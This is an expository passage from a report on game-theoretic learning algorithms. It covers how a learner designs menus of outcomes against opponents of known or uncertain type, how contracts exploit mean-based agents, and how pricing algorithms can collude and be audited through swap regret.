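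## Choosing the best menu when the opponent's aims are uncertain

Pareto-dominance rules out some menus but leaves infinitely many, and the best of these depends on the opponent. A learner that knows something about its opponent's payoffs can often do much better than a no-swap-regret algorithm. In the simplest case, the learner knows these payoffs exactly.

### A known opponent

If the learner in the prisoner's dilemma knows that it faces the ordinary optimizer, it can offer a one-sided deal in which the optimizer cooperates in every round, while the learner cooperates in a third of the rounds and defects in the others. If the optimizer ever defects, the learner defects in every remaining round.

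The optimizer gets 1/3 × 3 = 1 per round from this offer, and the learner gets 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 5 = 13/3, or about 4.33. If the optimizer refuses, it faces a constant defector and gets at most 1, so it is indifferent and accepts under the usual tie-break. Against the same opponent, tit-for-tat earned the learner only 3.

No other algorithm does better. The optimizer can guarantee itself at least 1 per round by always defecting. The learner's favourite outcome is (C, D), where the optimizer gets 0, so the learner has to replace some of these rounds with other outcomes to bring the optimizer up to 1. For each unit of payoff the optimizer gains, the learner loses 2/3 if the replacement rounds are (C, C), 1 if they are (D, C), and 4 if they are (D, D). The learner therefore loses least by using only (C, C) as the replacement, as the offer does.

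Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2023), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, show that the same reasoning works in every two-player game. The learner first computes the optimizer's threat value, the lowest payoff to which it can hold the optimizer:

min over y of max over x of u_O(x, y).

It then finds the CSP that maximizes u_L(φ) among those that give the optimizer at least this much. Both steps are linear programs, so they can be solved in polynomial time. Collina and colleagues credit Zuo and Tang (2015) with a similar method for infinitely repeated games. Zuo and Tang's learner is an automaton that may need infinitely many states.

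In a game of fixed length, the order of the rounds also matters. The 2023 construction puts the optimizer's worst rounds first and adds a small bonus at the end. With 300 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the schedule is:

1. (C, D) for 198 rounds.
2. (C, C) for 99 rounds.
3. (D, C), the optimizer's favourite, for the last 3 rounds.

The optimizer gets 312 in total if it follows the schedule and 300 if it defects throughout. At every later point it also does better by staying on the schedule than by leaving it. If the rounds of (C, C) came first, it could collect 297 from them and then defect for the rest of the game, for 498 in all. The learner averages 4.29 under the schedule, slightly less than 13/3. This shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T, though in games with many actions the schedule may need a very long cycle to get the proportions right. A randomized version avoids that problem,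 but its shortfall shrinks only like 1/T^(1/4).

### Two possible opponents

Suppose the optimizer is one of two types, each with its own payoff function, and the learner does not know which. The following example and its payoffs are invented for this report.

| | (C, C) | (C, D) | (D, C) | (D, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner's payoff** | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Ordinary type's payoff** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
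| **Cooperative type's payoff** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The two types are equally likely. The cooperative type prefers to cooperate whatever the learner does, so a learner that recognized it could always defect and get 5. If the learner could recognize both types, it would average (13/3 + 5)/2, or about 4.67.

The learner can't get this much without knowing the type, because the cooperative type would accept the offer meant for the ordinary type. That offer, one third (C, C) and two thirds (C, D), is worth 7/3 to the cooperative type, which gets only 1 from cooperating with a learner that always defects. If the learner makes only this offer, it gets 13/3 from each type. If it makes no offer and always defects, it gets 1 from the ordinary type and 5 from the cooperative type, an average of 3.

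A menu with two offers does better than either. Offer A is 4/5 (C, D) and 1/5 (D, C), and offer B is 9/10 (C, D) and 1/10 (C, C). If the optimizer accepts neither, or departs from the schedule it chose, the learner defects permanently.

| | Offer A | Offer B | Best result against permanent defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary type's payoff** | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| **Cooperative type's payoff** | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
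| **Learner's payoff** | 4 | 4.8 | 1 from the ordinary type, 5 from the cooperative type |

The ordinary type chooses A and the cooperative type chooses B, so the learner averages 4.4.

Offer A uses rounds of (D, C) to raise the ordinary type's payoff to 1. These rounds are worse for the learner than rounds of (C, C), but the cooperative type also values them less. Offer A is worth only 1.4 to the cooperative type, whereas it would be worth 7/3 if it used (C, C) instead. The learner can therefore concede much less to the cooperative type in offer B and still stop it from taking A. Compared with the single offer, the learner loses 1/3 against the ordinary type and gains 7/15 against the cooperative type.

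The best menu depends on how likely each type is:

| Probability of the ordinary type | Offer to the ordinary type | Offer to the cooperative type | Learner's payoff from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7/37 (about 0.19) | 4/7 (C, D), 1/7 (D, C), 2/7 (D, D) | (C, D) | 22/7 (about 3.14); 5 |
| Between 7/37 and 7/12 | 4/5 (C, D), 1/5 (D, C) | 9/10 (C, D), 1/10 (C, C) | 4; 4.8 |
| Above 7/12 (about 0.58) | 2/3 (C, D), 1/3 (C, C) | The same | 13/3; 13/3 |

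If the ordinary type is rare, the learner concedes nothing to the cooperative type. It includes mutual defection in the ordinary type's offer, which makes that offer so unattractive to the cooperative type that it is willing to cooperate with a learner that always defects. If the ordinary type is common, the learner does better not to separate the types.

The menu with offers A and B depends on how two ties are broken. The ordinary type is indifferent between A and permanent defection, and the cooperative type is indifferent between A and B. The learner can break both ties by moving one more percentage point of rounds in each offer, from (C, D) to (D, C) in A and from (C, D) to (C, C) in B. The ordinary type then gets 1.05 from A, and the cooperative type gets 1.44 from B and 1.42 from A. The learner's average falls to 4.365, which is still above 13/3.

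Even this menu has little margin for error. If the ordinary type values mutual defection at 1.1 instead of 1, it refuses both offers, and the learner gets 1 instead of 3.95 from that type. A learner unsure of the exact payoffs should therefore concede more than the calculation requires, or add more types to its list.

### One outcome for each type

In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. The learner has m actions, the optimizer has n actions and k possible types, and type i has probability αᵢ. The learner doesn't have to search through all algorithms or even all menus, because its average payoff depends only on the outcome that each type picks. It can therefore assign one CSP φᵢ to each type and choose the assignment that maximizes

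α₁u_L(φ₁) + … + α_k u_L(φ_k).

Economists use the same device, called the revelation principle, to design auctions and contracts. An assignment is feasible only if each type prefers its own CSP to those of the other types and the learner has a fallback that no type prefers to its own CSP. The hard part is checking whether such a fallback exists.

The fallback is easy to find if the learner insists on a no-regret algorithm. Since every no-regret menu contains M_NSR, a no-swap-regret algorithm can always serve as the fallback. An assignment is then feasible exactly when three conditions hold:

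1. Every φᵢ leaves the learner without regret.
2. Every type likes its own φᵢ at least as much as any other type's.
3. Every type gets at least its Stackelberg value, the most it could get from M_NSR.

All of these are linear inequalities, so the problem is a linear program with kmn variables, and the learner can find its exact optimum in polynomial time. The final menu is the convex hull of M_NSR and the k assigned outcomes. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find this striking because the corresponding single-round problem, in which a leader commits to one mixed strategy against a follower of unknown type, is NP-hard.

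The next game, adapted from their paper, shows how much a learner can gain over M_NSR even against a single known type. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff first.

| | Learner plays A | Learner plays B | Learner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimizer plays R** | 0, 0 | 0, 7.1 | 3, 7 |
| **Optimizer plays S** | 1, 3 | 1, 2.1 | 0, 1 |

C always gives the learner less than B, so a no-swap-regret learner plays C in at most a vanishing share of rounds. The optimizer then gains nothing from R, so it plays S. The learner responds with A, and the optimizer gets 1 while the learner gets 3. If the learner also offers an even mix of (R, C) and (S, A), that mix gives the optimizer 2 and the learner 5. The learner has no regret under the mix, since its best single action, B, would have averaged only 4.6. Its swap regret is 0.05, because B would have given it 0.1 more in each round of C. Accepting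 this swap regret raises the learner's payoff from 3 to 5.

The learner can do better by solving the linear program. It can offer 1/28 (S, A), 9/28 (R, C) and 18/28 (R, B), which gives the optimizer exactly its Stackelberg value of 1 and the learner about 6.92. Always playing B would have given the learner the same payoff, so its regret is zero. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the best offer leaves the optimizer indifferent.

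### When no regret is not a condition

The learner may be able to do even better if it accepts regret. In the prisoner's dilemma it must accept regret, because every offer above requires it to cooperate in a fixed share of rounds. But without the no-regret condition, some possible menus don't contain M_NSR, so the learner needs another fallback.

Given an assignment of a CSP φᵢ to each type i, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider the set of all CSPs that give each type i no more than its assigned payoff, u_O,i(φᵢ). This is the largest set from which every type would still pick its assigned CSP, so the assignment is feasible if and only if the set contains every φᵢ and is a valid menu.

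The two-type example passes this test because defection is the harshest thing the learner can do to either type. In other games, what hurts one type may help another. Suppose one type earns 1 when the learner plays C and 0 otherwise, while a second type earns 1 when the learner plays D and 0 otherwise. The learner can hold either type to 0 if it knows which it faces. But the two payoffs add up to 1 in every round, so no algorithm can cap both at 0.3.

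A 2009 procedure by Mannor and Tsitsiklis can test whether the learner can enforce a given list of caps. It decides approximately whether a player can steer the average of a vector of payoffs into a given set. If the learner can't, the procedure returns a strategy of the optimizer to which the learner has no adequate reply. That strategy rules out a whole region of lists, and a standard search method uses it to choose the next list to test. The search works because the feasible lists form a convex set. If the learner can enforce two lists of caps, it can enforce their average by mixing its replies.

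Altogether, the method finds a menu within ε of the best in time

(mnk/ε)^O(min(mn, k)).

The exponent in the running time grows with the smaller of mn, the number of action pairs, and k, the number of types. This is because the learner can test either the full table of action pairs or just the list of the types' payoffs. With ten actions for each player and three types, the exponent is on the order of 3 rather than 100. For a fixed number of types, the running time is therefore polynomial in the size of the game. The guarantee assumes that each type accepts its assigned outcome even if another outcome is better for it by up to ε.

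The method becomes impractical when both the game and the list of types are large, because testing whether a menu is valid is NP-hard even for sets of caps like these. This doesn't prove that finding the best menu is hard, but any fast method would have to avoid this test.

### Aiming at the worst case

Suppose the learner does not know how likely each type is and wants the highest payoff it can guarantee against whichever type appears. In the two-type example, the best menu is the one with the single offer, which gives the learner 13/3 against both types. No menu can guarantee more, since 13/3 is the most the learner can get from the ordinary type even when it knows it is facing that type.

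For this objective, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues avoid the hard test. Their algorithm starts with a very high target V for the learner's payoff and assigns each type its favourite outcome among those worth at least V to the learner. It then tries to enforce the corresponding caps without knowing whether this is possible. If it fails, it lowers V by ε and starts again.

In the two-type example, let V start at 5 and fall in steps of 0.1. At V = 5 the only possible outcome is (C, D), which is worth 0 to the ordinary type, so the ordinary type does better by defecting. At V = 4.4 both types' favourite outcome is 70 per cent (C, D) and 30 per cent (C, C). This is worth 2.2 to the cooperative type and 0.9 to the ordinary type, which still does better by defecting.

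The learner detects this by running multiplicative weights over the types. It starts with equal weights, and in every round it looks for a strategy that keeps the weighted average of the types' payoffs at or below the weighted average of their caps, whatever the optimizer plays. At first, the learner can meet this condition by defecting. But if the optimizer keeps defecting, the ordinary type's payoff is 0.1 above its cap in every round and the cooperative type's is 2.2 below, so the weight shifts to the ordinary type. Once this weight exceeds 22/23, no strategy meets the condition, and the learner lowers its target to 4.3. The ordinary type's offer is now worth 1.05, more than that type can get by defecting, and the learner can enforce the caps for the rest of the game. The final target is within ε of 13/3, as the theorem guarantees.

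An optimizer cannot gain by waiting to challenge a target, because each new set of caps is at least as generous as the last. Each round takes only polynomial time. The paper conjectures that computing the best guarantee is NP-hard, and the learner leaves that work to the optimizer, which must either show that a target is too ambitious or accept the offer that goes with it. An optimizer that is unable to do this may leave the learner with more than the guarantee. Whether a similar method works for the average payoff is an open question.

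### Learning the type from a choice

In the two-type example, the optimizer reveals its type when it chooses between A and B. *Learning in Online Principal-Agent Interactions*, by Han, Albert and Xu, studies how quickly a principal can learn an agent's type from such choices. In one example, a seller offers every probability x of receiving an item at a price p(x). If p(x) = x²/2, a buyer who values the item at v gains vx − x²/2, which is highest at x = v, so the buyer's first choice reveals v exactly. A seller who posts one price at a time would need a number of rounds that grows logarithmically with the number of possible values.

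The same idea works in many other games. The principal chooses a central strategy and offers all strategies within a small distance of it, such that no type changes its own action anywhere in that range. Each type then picks the strategy in the direction in which its payoff rises fastest. If no two types share the same direction, a single choice identifies the agent's type. When payoffs are drawn at random, the directions all differ with probability 1.

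The method fails when the principal has only two actions in a Stackelberg game. The principal's mixed strategies then lie on a line, and each type prefers one end or the other of the range offered, so a single choice can distinguish at most two types. A longer procedure can still identify the agent's type among k types in about log₂ k rounds, or about ten rounds for 1,000 types, as long as no type has an action that is always best.

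These results assume that the agent picks what is best in the current round. An agent that expects the principal to use what its choice reveals in later rounds may choose differently. Suppose the seller offers the price list once and then charges the revealed value in every later round. A buyer with a value of 0.8 who chooses honestly gains 0.32 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If the buyer chooses x = 0.4 instead, it gains 0.24 in the first round and 0.4 in every later round.

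In the pricing problem, a committed seller cannot get around this. If the buyer's value is fixed and the buyer is patient, the best the seller can do on average is to charge the best single price in every round. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, call this the No Learning Theorem and argue that pricing is an exception. Here is their main example, with the leader as the learner and two equally likely types of follower as the optimizer:

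| Outcome | Learner's payoff | First type's payoff | Second type's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(J, P)** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **(J, Q)** | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **(K, P)** | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| **(K, Q)** | 7 | 2 | 3 |

In this model, the optimizer sees the learner's mixed strategy in each round before it moves. The learner's best fixed strategy is to play P a third of the time, which earns it 5 1/6 per round. In a game of two rounds, it can instead start with Q and continue with Q if the optimizer plays J, but switch to an equal mixture of P and Q if the optimizer plays K. The first type plays J twice. The second type plays K twice; it gives up 1 in the first round to get 1 more in the second, so it is indifferent, and the tie-break favours the learner. The learner averages 5 3/8.

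Albert and colleagues prove that, in games with randomly drawn follower payoffs, the probability that the learner can profit from what it learns approaches 1 as the number of types grows. Their proof requires a group of types whose best responses to the learner's best fixed strategy differ from those of all other types. The learner plays this strategy until the last round, when it switches only if the optimizer has behaved like a member of the group throughout. In a long enough game, the other types would lose more by imitating the group for so many rounds than they could gain in the last one.

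Pricing fails the condition because at the best fixed price some type of buyer is indifferent between buying and not buying. The exception is narrow. When buyers value an item at 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability, a seller who can charge 96 earns 32 per round and cannot improve on that. If the seller can choose only among prices of 22, 40 and 61, or mixtures of them, the best fixed policy earns 23 1/3 per round. Over two rounds, the seller can earn 26 1/6 per round by asking 61 first and then, if the buyer refuses, mixing prices to average 35.

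### Whether the opponent sees and believes the algorithm

All these menus rest on the assumption that the optimizer knows the learner's algorithm. But Waizmann (2025) finds in *AI in Action* that a firm can earn more with an opaque algorithm than with a transparent one.

In his main example, a retailer chooses the quality of its customer service, and each consumer decides whether to have a defective product repaired or to return it. Under one set of market conditions, the payoffs are as follows, with the retailer's first:

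| | Consumer asks for repair | Consumer returns product |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low quality** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The retailer uses Q-learning, which estimates the profit from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes experiments. Consumers get only an imperfect signal of the current quality. If they can see the past actions and profits, they can work out the estimates and predict the next action. Suppose low quality has the higher estimate. Consumers then expect low quality, dismiss any sign of high quality as noise and return the product. When the algorithm experiments with high quality, it therefore earns 0, so low quality, which earns 1, keeps the higher estimate. The retailer would earn 2 if consumers could see it offering high quality.

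If consumers cannot see the history, they respond more to the signal, and the algorithm learns the policy that maximizes its long-run profit. Consumers may also benefit, since in the example they get 3 from a high-quality repair and 1 from returning a product after low-quality service. Hiding the history has no advantage if consumers can observe the current action perfectly.

The algorithm that Waizmann calls opaque hides only the data it has received. Consumers know its rule and parameters, as they do when it is transparent, so it is not secret in the sense that matters for menus. Each consumer appears only once, so nobody plans a sequence of moves to influence the algorithm. A long-run optimizer who faces the learner alone already knows most of the data, because they consist of its own past moves. The learner may therefore gain by publishing its rule and keeping other customers' histories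 private.

The optimizer must also believe that the learner will stick to its rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanent defection is credible because the learner prefers to defect in any single round. The promise to cooperate is harder to believe. In the schedule for 300 rounds, the learner collects 990 in the first 198 rounds, when the optimizer has received almost none of what it was promised. If nothing binds the learner, it can go on defecting, and an optimizer that foresees this will refuse from the start. Repeating two rounds of (C, D) and one of (C, C) reduces the problem because the optimizer never waits more than two rounds for its reward.

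Without commitment, learning becomes difficult. Albert and colleagues point to the ratchet effect, which economists have studied in principal-agent relations. An agent that shows it can produce a lot expects a more demanding schedule next time, so it deliberately produces less. In the two-type example, the cooperative type would have the same reason to hide its type. If the learner could change its rule after seeing the optimizer choose offer B, it would defect forever, because that choice reveals a type that cooperates anyway.

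### Opponents who do not plan for the long run

The single offer in the prisoner's dilemma also fails against an optimizer that discounts the future even slightly. After each round of (C, C), this optimizer can follow the schedule and get 0, 0 and 3 in the next cycle, or defect and get 1, 1 and 1. The totals are equal, but the schedule's payoff comes later, so the optimizer defects.

A more generous offer can solve this problem. Suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much to the optimizer as the one before, and the learner offers a schedule that alternates between (C, D) and (C, C). Just before a (C, D) round, staying on the schedule gives the optimizer a discounted average of 3 × 0.9/1.9, or about 1.42 per round, while leaving gives 1. Just before a (C, C) round, staying gives about 1.58, while defecting once against a cooperator and getting 1 from then on gives 1.4. The optimizer therefore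 always stays, and the learner gets an average of 4 per round instead of 13/3.

The optimizer may also be unable to compute its best response. Collina and colleagues show that this can be computationally hard even if the learner's algorithm runs in polynomial time. Their schedules avoid the problem because the optimizer only has to compare following the schedule with deviating from it. A learner that publishes a complicated rule cannot rely on the optimizer to find the outcome the learner intended.

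### When both players choose their algorithms

The learner's advantage comes partly from committing before the optimizer does. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) instead studies equilibria in which both players choose algorithms and neither would gain by switching. One player knows exactly which game it is playing, while the other has only a signal that is sometimes uninformative. Each player's benchmark is the average payoff it would get if it knew the game and could commit to one mixed strategy, with the other player best-responding.

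The informed player can always reach this benchmark in an equilibrium where it plays its best fixed strategy and the other player runs a no-swap-regret algorithm. In some cases, the uninformed player cannot reach the benchmark in any equilibrium, no matter how many rounds they play or how accurate the imperfect signal is.

The proof uses two equally likely games in which the uninformed player has the same payoffs, so it cannot tell from them which game it is in. To reach its benchmark, it would have to steer play to a different outcome in each game. But the informed player prefers the first game's outcome in both games, so it plays the second game as if it were the first. Similarly, if the learner reserved the single offer for the ordinary type, the cooperative type would behave like the ordinary type.

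In some of the equilibria that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct, the uninformed player eventually identifies the game from the other player's behaviour but still falls short of its benchmark. It cannot use what it has learned, because if it did, the informed player would stop revealing the game. It could reach the benchmark if the information came from an outside source that became more accurate over time.

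The result does not limit what a committed learner can get, because the proof relies on the uninformed player also being free to change its algorithm. In the two-type example, the learner's benchmark is 3, since its best fixed strategy against either type is to defect, and the menu with offers A and B brings it 4.4. However, the incentive constraints are the same in both settings. Whenever one type can gain by imitating another, the learner must either offer that type enough to remove the gain or treat the two types the same.

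## Menus that make cooperation possible

All the profitable offers to the ordinary optimizer relied on getting it to cooperate, although in any single round it gains by defecting. A menu can achieve this without any goodwill on the optimizer's side if three conditions hold:

1. The menu contains an outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection.
2. The optimizer likes everything else on the menu less.
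3. The optimizer knows the algorithm and cares about its long-run payoff.

Tit-for-tat meets the first two conditions because its triangle gives the optimizer 3 at (C, C) and less everywhere else. A learner that always cooperates meets only the first, since its menu also contains (D, C), where the optimizer gets 5. The menu of a learner that always defects contains no mutually good outcome.

How patient the optimizer must be depends on the menu's punishments. Suppose each round counts δ times as much to the optimizer as the round before. Alternating between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat gives it a discounted average of 5/(1 + δ), so it prefers steady cooperation only if δ is at least 2/3. Defecting against grim trigger brings 5 once and 1 in every later round. The discounted average is 5 − 4δ, so cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is at least 1/2. Grim trigger can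 therefore sustain cooperation with an optimizer whose δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, which would exploit tit-for-tat. But a single accidental defection permanently ends cooperation with grim trigger.

### Why no-regret learners defect

A no-regret learner in the prisoner's dilemma cannot offer a mutually good outcome. It has to defect in all but a vanishing share of rounds, so its menu is the same as that of constant defection, and both players average 1 against an ordinary optimizer. Accepting an average regret of 0.1 barely helps, because each round of mutual cooperation adds 2 to the total regret, which limits cooperation to at most 5 per cent of the rounds.

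Regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, so it counts tit-for-tat's steady cooperation as a loss of 2 per round, although a constant defector would have earned 2 less per round than tit-for-tat against the same optimizer. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* describes the general problem that, when an opponent adapts, a player's choices now affect the payoffs available to it later.

### Cooperation and fairness

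Cooperation can leave almost all the gains with one player. The offer worth 13/3 to the learner gives the optimizer only what it would get from mutual defection, and a self-interested learner would give the optimizer just enough more to break the tie. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, gives each player 3.

Tit-for-tat also keeps the two payoffs equal if the optimizer chooses something other than cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma,

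u_L(φ) − u_O(φ) = 5 [φ(C, D) − φ(D, C)],

and the two shares in the brackets are equal everywhere in tit-for-tat's triangle. Neither player can get ahead of the other in the long run. Adding (C, D) to the menu, which never hurts the learner, destroys this property.

Suppose a designer wants to maximize the learner's payoff plus w times the optimizer's. Starting from (C, D), the designer can raise the optimizer's payoff by replacing rounds of (C, D) with (C, C), which lowers the learner's payoff by 2/3 for each unit the optimizer gains. Once all rounds are (C, C), the designer can raise the optimizer's payoff further only by using (D, C), which lowers the learner's payoff by 3/2 per unit. If w is below 2/3, the designer should make the one-sided offer. If w is between 2/3 and 3/2, the best outcome is (C, C), so a designer can choose an equal split here without valuing both players exactly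 equally.

In less symmetric games, the designer may have to choose between a high total and an equal split. Suppose mutual cooperation gives the optimizer 2 and the learner 4, with the other payoffs unchanged. Cooperating in every round gives the highest total, 6. Replacing 2/7 of these rounds with (D, C) gives each player 20/7, or about 2.86, but lowers the total to 5.71. If both outcomes are on the menu, the optimizer will pick the equal split over steady cooperation because it gets more from it.

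Adding an outcome to a menu never lowers the optimizer's payoff, since the optimizer can always keep its old choice, but it can raise or lower the learner's. A designer who cares about both players therefore mainly has to decide which outcomes to leave out, and needs an estimate of the optimizer's payoffs in units comparable to the learner's to do so.

A learner can sometimes take the optimizer's payoff into account without accepting regret. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* gives pairs of algorithms that reach a chosen outcome while keeping their regret guarantees. A designer can choose that outcome by its total payoff, for example, or by a min-max criterion.

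Under such a limit, the learner in the previous section's game with optimizer actions R and S can raise the optimizer's payoff by 1.8 by giving up 0.32 of its own. Its most profitable no-regret offer gave it 6.92 and the optimizer 1. The no-regret outcome with the highest total is 90 per cent (R, C) and 10 per cent (S, A), which gives the learner 6.6 and the optimizer 2.8.

### A contract that stops paying

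An employment contract can benefit both sides even if the worker has no strategy for securing cooperation. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who hires an agent for many rounds. In each round the agent chooses how much effort to make and bears the cost, and more effort makes success more likely. The principal can't see the effort, and so pays the agent a share of the reward from success. The principal is the optimizer, and the agent is a learner with a mean-based algorithm.

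Their introductory example is the game with actions A, B and C from the section on manipulation, where N means paying nothing and Y means paying the whole reward. The exploit described there is to offer slightly more than two thirds of the reward for half of the game and then nothing. If the highest effort costs very slightly more, the best fixed contract and the exploit both leave the agent with 0, so switching from the contract to the exploit raises the total payoff by a quarter without hurting the agent.

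With more levels of effort, both sides can gain. In the following invented example, success is worth 32 to the principal:

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success | Expected reward | Share needed to induce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 5/16 | 10 | 10% |
| Medium | 4 | 1/2 | 16 | 50% |
| High | 16 | 1 | 32 | 75% |

The best fixed share is 10 per cent. The principal then averages 9 and the agent 0, whereas fixed shares of 50 or 75 per cent bring the principal only 8. In a game of 1,200 rounds, suppose the principal instead offers just over 75 per cent for 800 rounds and nothing for the last 400. The agent's running totals for each level of effort are approximately:

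| After round | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 5,200 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 0 |

The agent puts in high effort while the pay lasts. When the pay stops, the total for high effort falls fastest, so the agent drops to medium effort and stays there until the end. The principal earns 8 per round and then 16, for an average of 10.67. The agent earns 8 per round and then loses 4, for an average of 4.

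The agent has no regret, because medium effort throughout would also have earned it 4,800. But it worked unpaid for 400 rounds, and making no effort in those rounds would have saved it 1,600, so its average swap regret is 4/3. A no-swap-regret agent would soon have stopped working when it wasn't paid. The principal could then do no better than the fixed share of 10 per cent, and both sides would earn less.

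Guruganesh and colleagues prove that when the principal can only pay the agent a share of the reward, its best plan against a mean-based agent is to pay a fixed share for some time and then nothing. In some games, the best plan is to pay a fixed share throughout. They also construct games with n levels of effort in which the switch to paying nothing multiplies the total payoff by a factor that grows in proportion to n, and the agent's payoff by a factor that grows like log n. Both players still gain after small changes to these games. But in many other games, the agent does worse than under the best fixed contract.

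The principal also needs to know when the game will end. If the game in the example ended after round 800, the principal would have averaged 8, less than the 9 it could have earned with a fixed share. Guruganesh and colleagues show that the advantage a principal can guarantee over the best fixed contract shrinks towards zero as the range of possible game lengths widens.

### When it pays to give up a regret guarantee

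The agent in this example kept its no-regret guarantee and did without the stronger one. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* asks when a player gains by giving up such guarantees altogether, if its opponent continues to run a no-swap-regret algorithm. Here is an invented game of this kind between an employer and a worker, with the employer's payoff first:

| | Worker works | Worker shirks |
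|---|---|---|
| **Employer inspects** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Employer doesn't inspect** | 5, 1 | 0, 2 |

If both run no-swap-regret algorithms, the employer ends up inspecting half the time and the worker working half the time, so the employer averages 2.5 and the worker 1. If the employer instead commits to inspecting in slightly more than half of the rounds, whatever the worker does, the worker learns to work in almost every round. The employer's average rises to about 4.5, and the worker still gets 1. The employer now has an average regret of about 0.5, since it would have earned 5 by never inspecting a worker who always worked, but this worker works only because of the inspections.

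The paper proves that such opportunities are common. A pair of unrandomized actions is stable if neither player would gain by changing only its own action. In almost all games without a stable pair, at least one of two no-swap-regret players would gain by switching to its best fixed mixed strategy. The main exception is zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

The prisoner's dilemma has a stable pair, mutual defection, and neither of two no-swap-regret players can gain by switching alone. If one of them adopts tit-for-tat, the other still learns to defect, and tit-for-tat defects in return. Giving up the guarantee helps only if the opponent takes the learner's new rule into account when it plans. (Two players can also cooperate by making their commitments depend on each other, as the next section explains.)

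A player may also gain by weakening its guarantee from no-swap-regret to ordinary no-regret. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* describes games in which, against a no-swap-regret opponent, a player with the weaker guarantee never does worse than with the stronger one and sometimes does better.

### When the players cooperate at others' expense

The main objection to designing menus for cooperation is that cooperation between the players may harm people outside the game. For example, the prisoner's dilemma can model two competing shops, where cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means charging a low one. If both shops commit to tit-for-tat, they earn more because their customers pay more.

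Antitrust law is poorly equipped for this. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) explains that the United States and many other jurisdictions treat high prices as illegal collusion only if the sellers communicated. Economists usually look instead for prices kept high by the threat that sellers will punish any rival that undercuts them. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both contain such a threat, so a regulator could try to ban algorithms like them.

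*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that a ban on threats would not be enough to prevent collusion. In its basic model, two sellers with no costs choose prices from 1/k, 2/k, …, 1, where k is at least 20. One buyer always buys from the cheaper seller, and the sellers share the sale if they charge the same. In a single round, competition drives prices down to 2/k or less, while a monopolist would charge 1. One seller, the learner, runs any no-regret algorithm. The other seller, the optimizer, can use a strategy as simple as drawing its price from the same distribution in every round, which cannot threaten anyone because it never reacts.

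Suppose the optimizer draws its price uniformly at random from the whole range. If the price steps are very fine, a learner that charges p sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it learns to charge 1/2 and earns 1/4. The optimizer sells whenever its own price is below 1/2, and earns 1/8 on average. The buyer therefore pays 3/8 on average, although neither seller has made a threat.

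The optimizer can do better with another distribution. If prices can take any value, the optimizer can randomize its price so that it exceeds p with probability v/p for every p between v and 1. The learner then earns v at any price in this range, so a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The optimizer sells whenever its own price is lower, which earns it v × ln(1/v) on average. This is highest at v = 1/e, where each seller earns 1/e and the buyer pays 2/e, or about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best distributions for k up to 200 and found values close to this. Their proofs give much smaller constants, and they leave open an exact formula for a given k.

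The learner shares in the profits whatever plan the optimizer uses. To average c per round, the optimizer must charge at least c/2 in at least a share c/2 of the rounds. If the learner had always charged c/2, it would have made at least half of the sales in those rounds and earned an average of at least c²/8 per round overall, so a no-regret learner must do about as well. Neither seller is necessarily making a mistake. If the learner has no swap regret and the optimizer uses its best fixed distribution, neither can gain more than a vanishing amount per round by changing its algorithm, even if they chose their algorithms simultaneously.

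Similar results hold if buyers respond more gradually to price differences, provided they are sensitive enough. Prices do become competitive in the basic model if both sellers run mean-based no-regret algorithms, or if both have no swap regret. For mean-based sellers, the proof doesn't show that this happens within a realistic time, because its bound on the number of rounds grows like k^(3k), a 79-digit number for 20 prices.

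In this model the buyer always buys, so the average price equals the sum of the sellers' average payoffs, and the buyer loses whatever the sellers gain. A designer that counted the buyer's payoff equally would find no total gain from the higher price. In real markets, high prices also drive some buyers away, which lowers the total payoff.

### Auditing the sellers

One reply is to judge pricing algorithms by their results. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), by Hartline, Long and Zhang, proposes that regulators estimate each seller's swap regret from records of its prices and sales. Low swap regret means the seller responded well to the market it faced, which is how the paper defines competitive behaviour. The regulator doesn't need the source code. Because it may not know the seller's costs, a seller passes if its swap regret would be low at some cost within a plausible range.

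This audit would catch the optimizer in the example above. The learner charges almost 1 and passes because it has no swap regret. The optimizer fails because it earns only about 0.37 on average, when it could have earned almost 1 by always charging slightly less than the learner. Regulators therefore have to audit both sellers. The audit would also catch a seller that uses tit-for-tat to keep prices high, because undercutting a high-priced rival would look profitable in its records.

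A test for ordinary regret would be too weak, because sellers can pass it while charging high prices. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller manipulates a mean-based rival into charging high prices for a constant share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they could in any correlated equilibrium, and neither has any ordinary regret in the long run. The researchers' refined audit also drops the original's impractical requirement that a seller charge every possible price with some probability. For prices the seller never tried, it uses the highest regret that the data allow.

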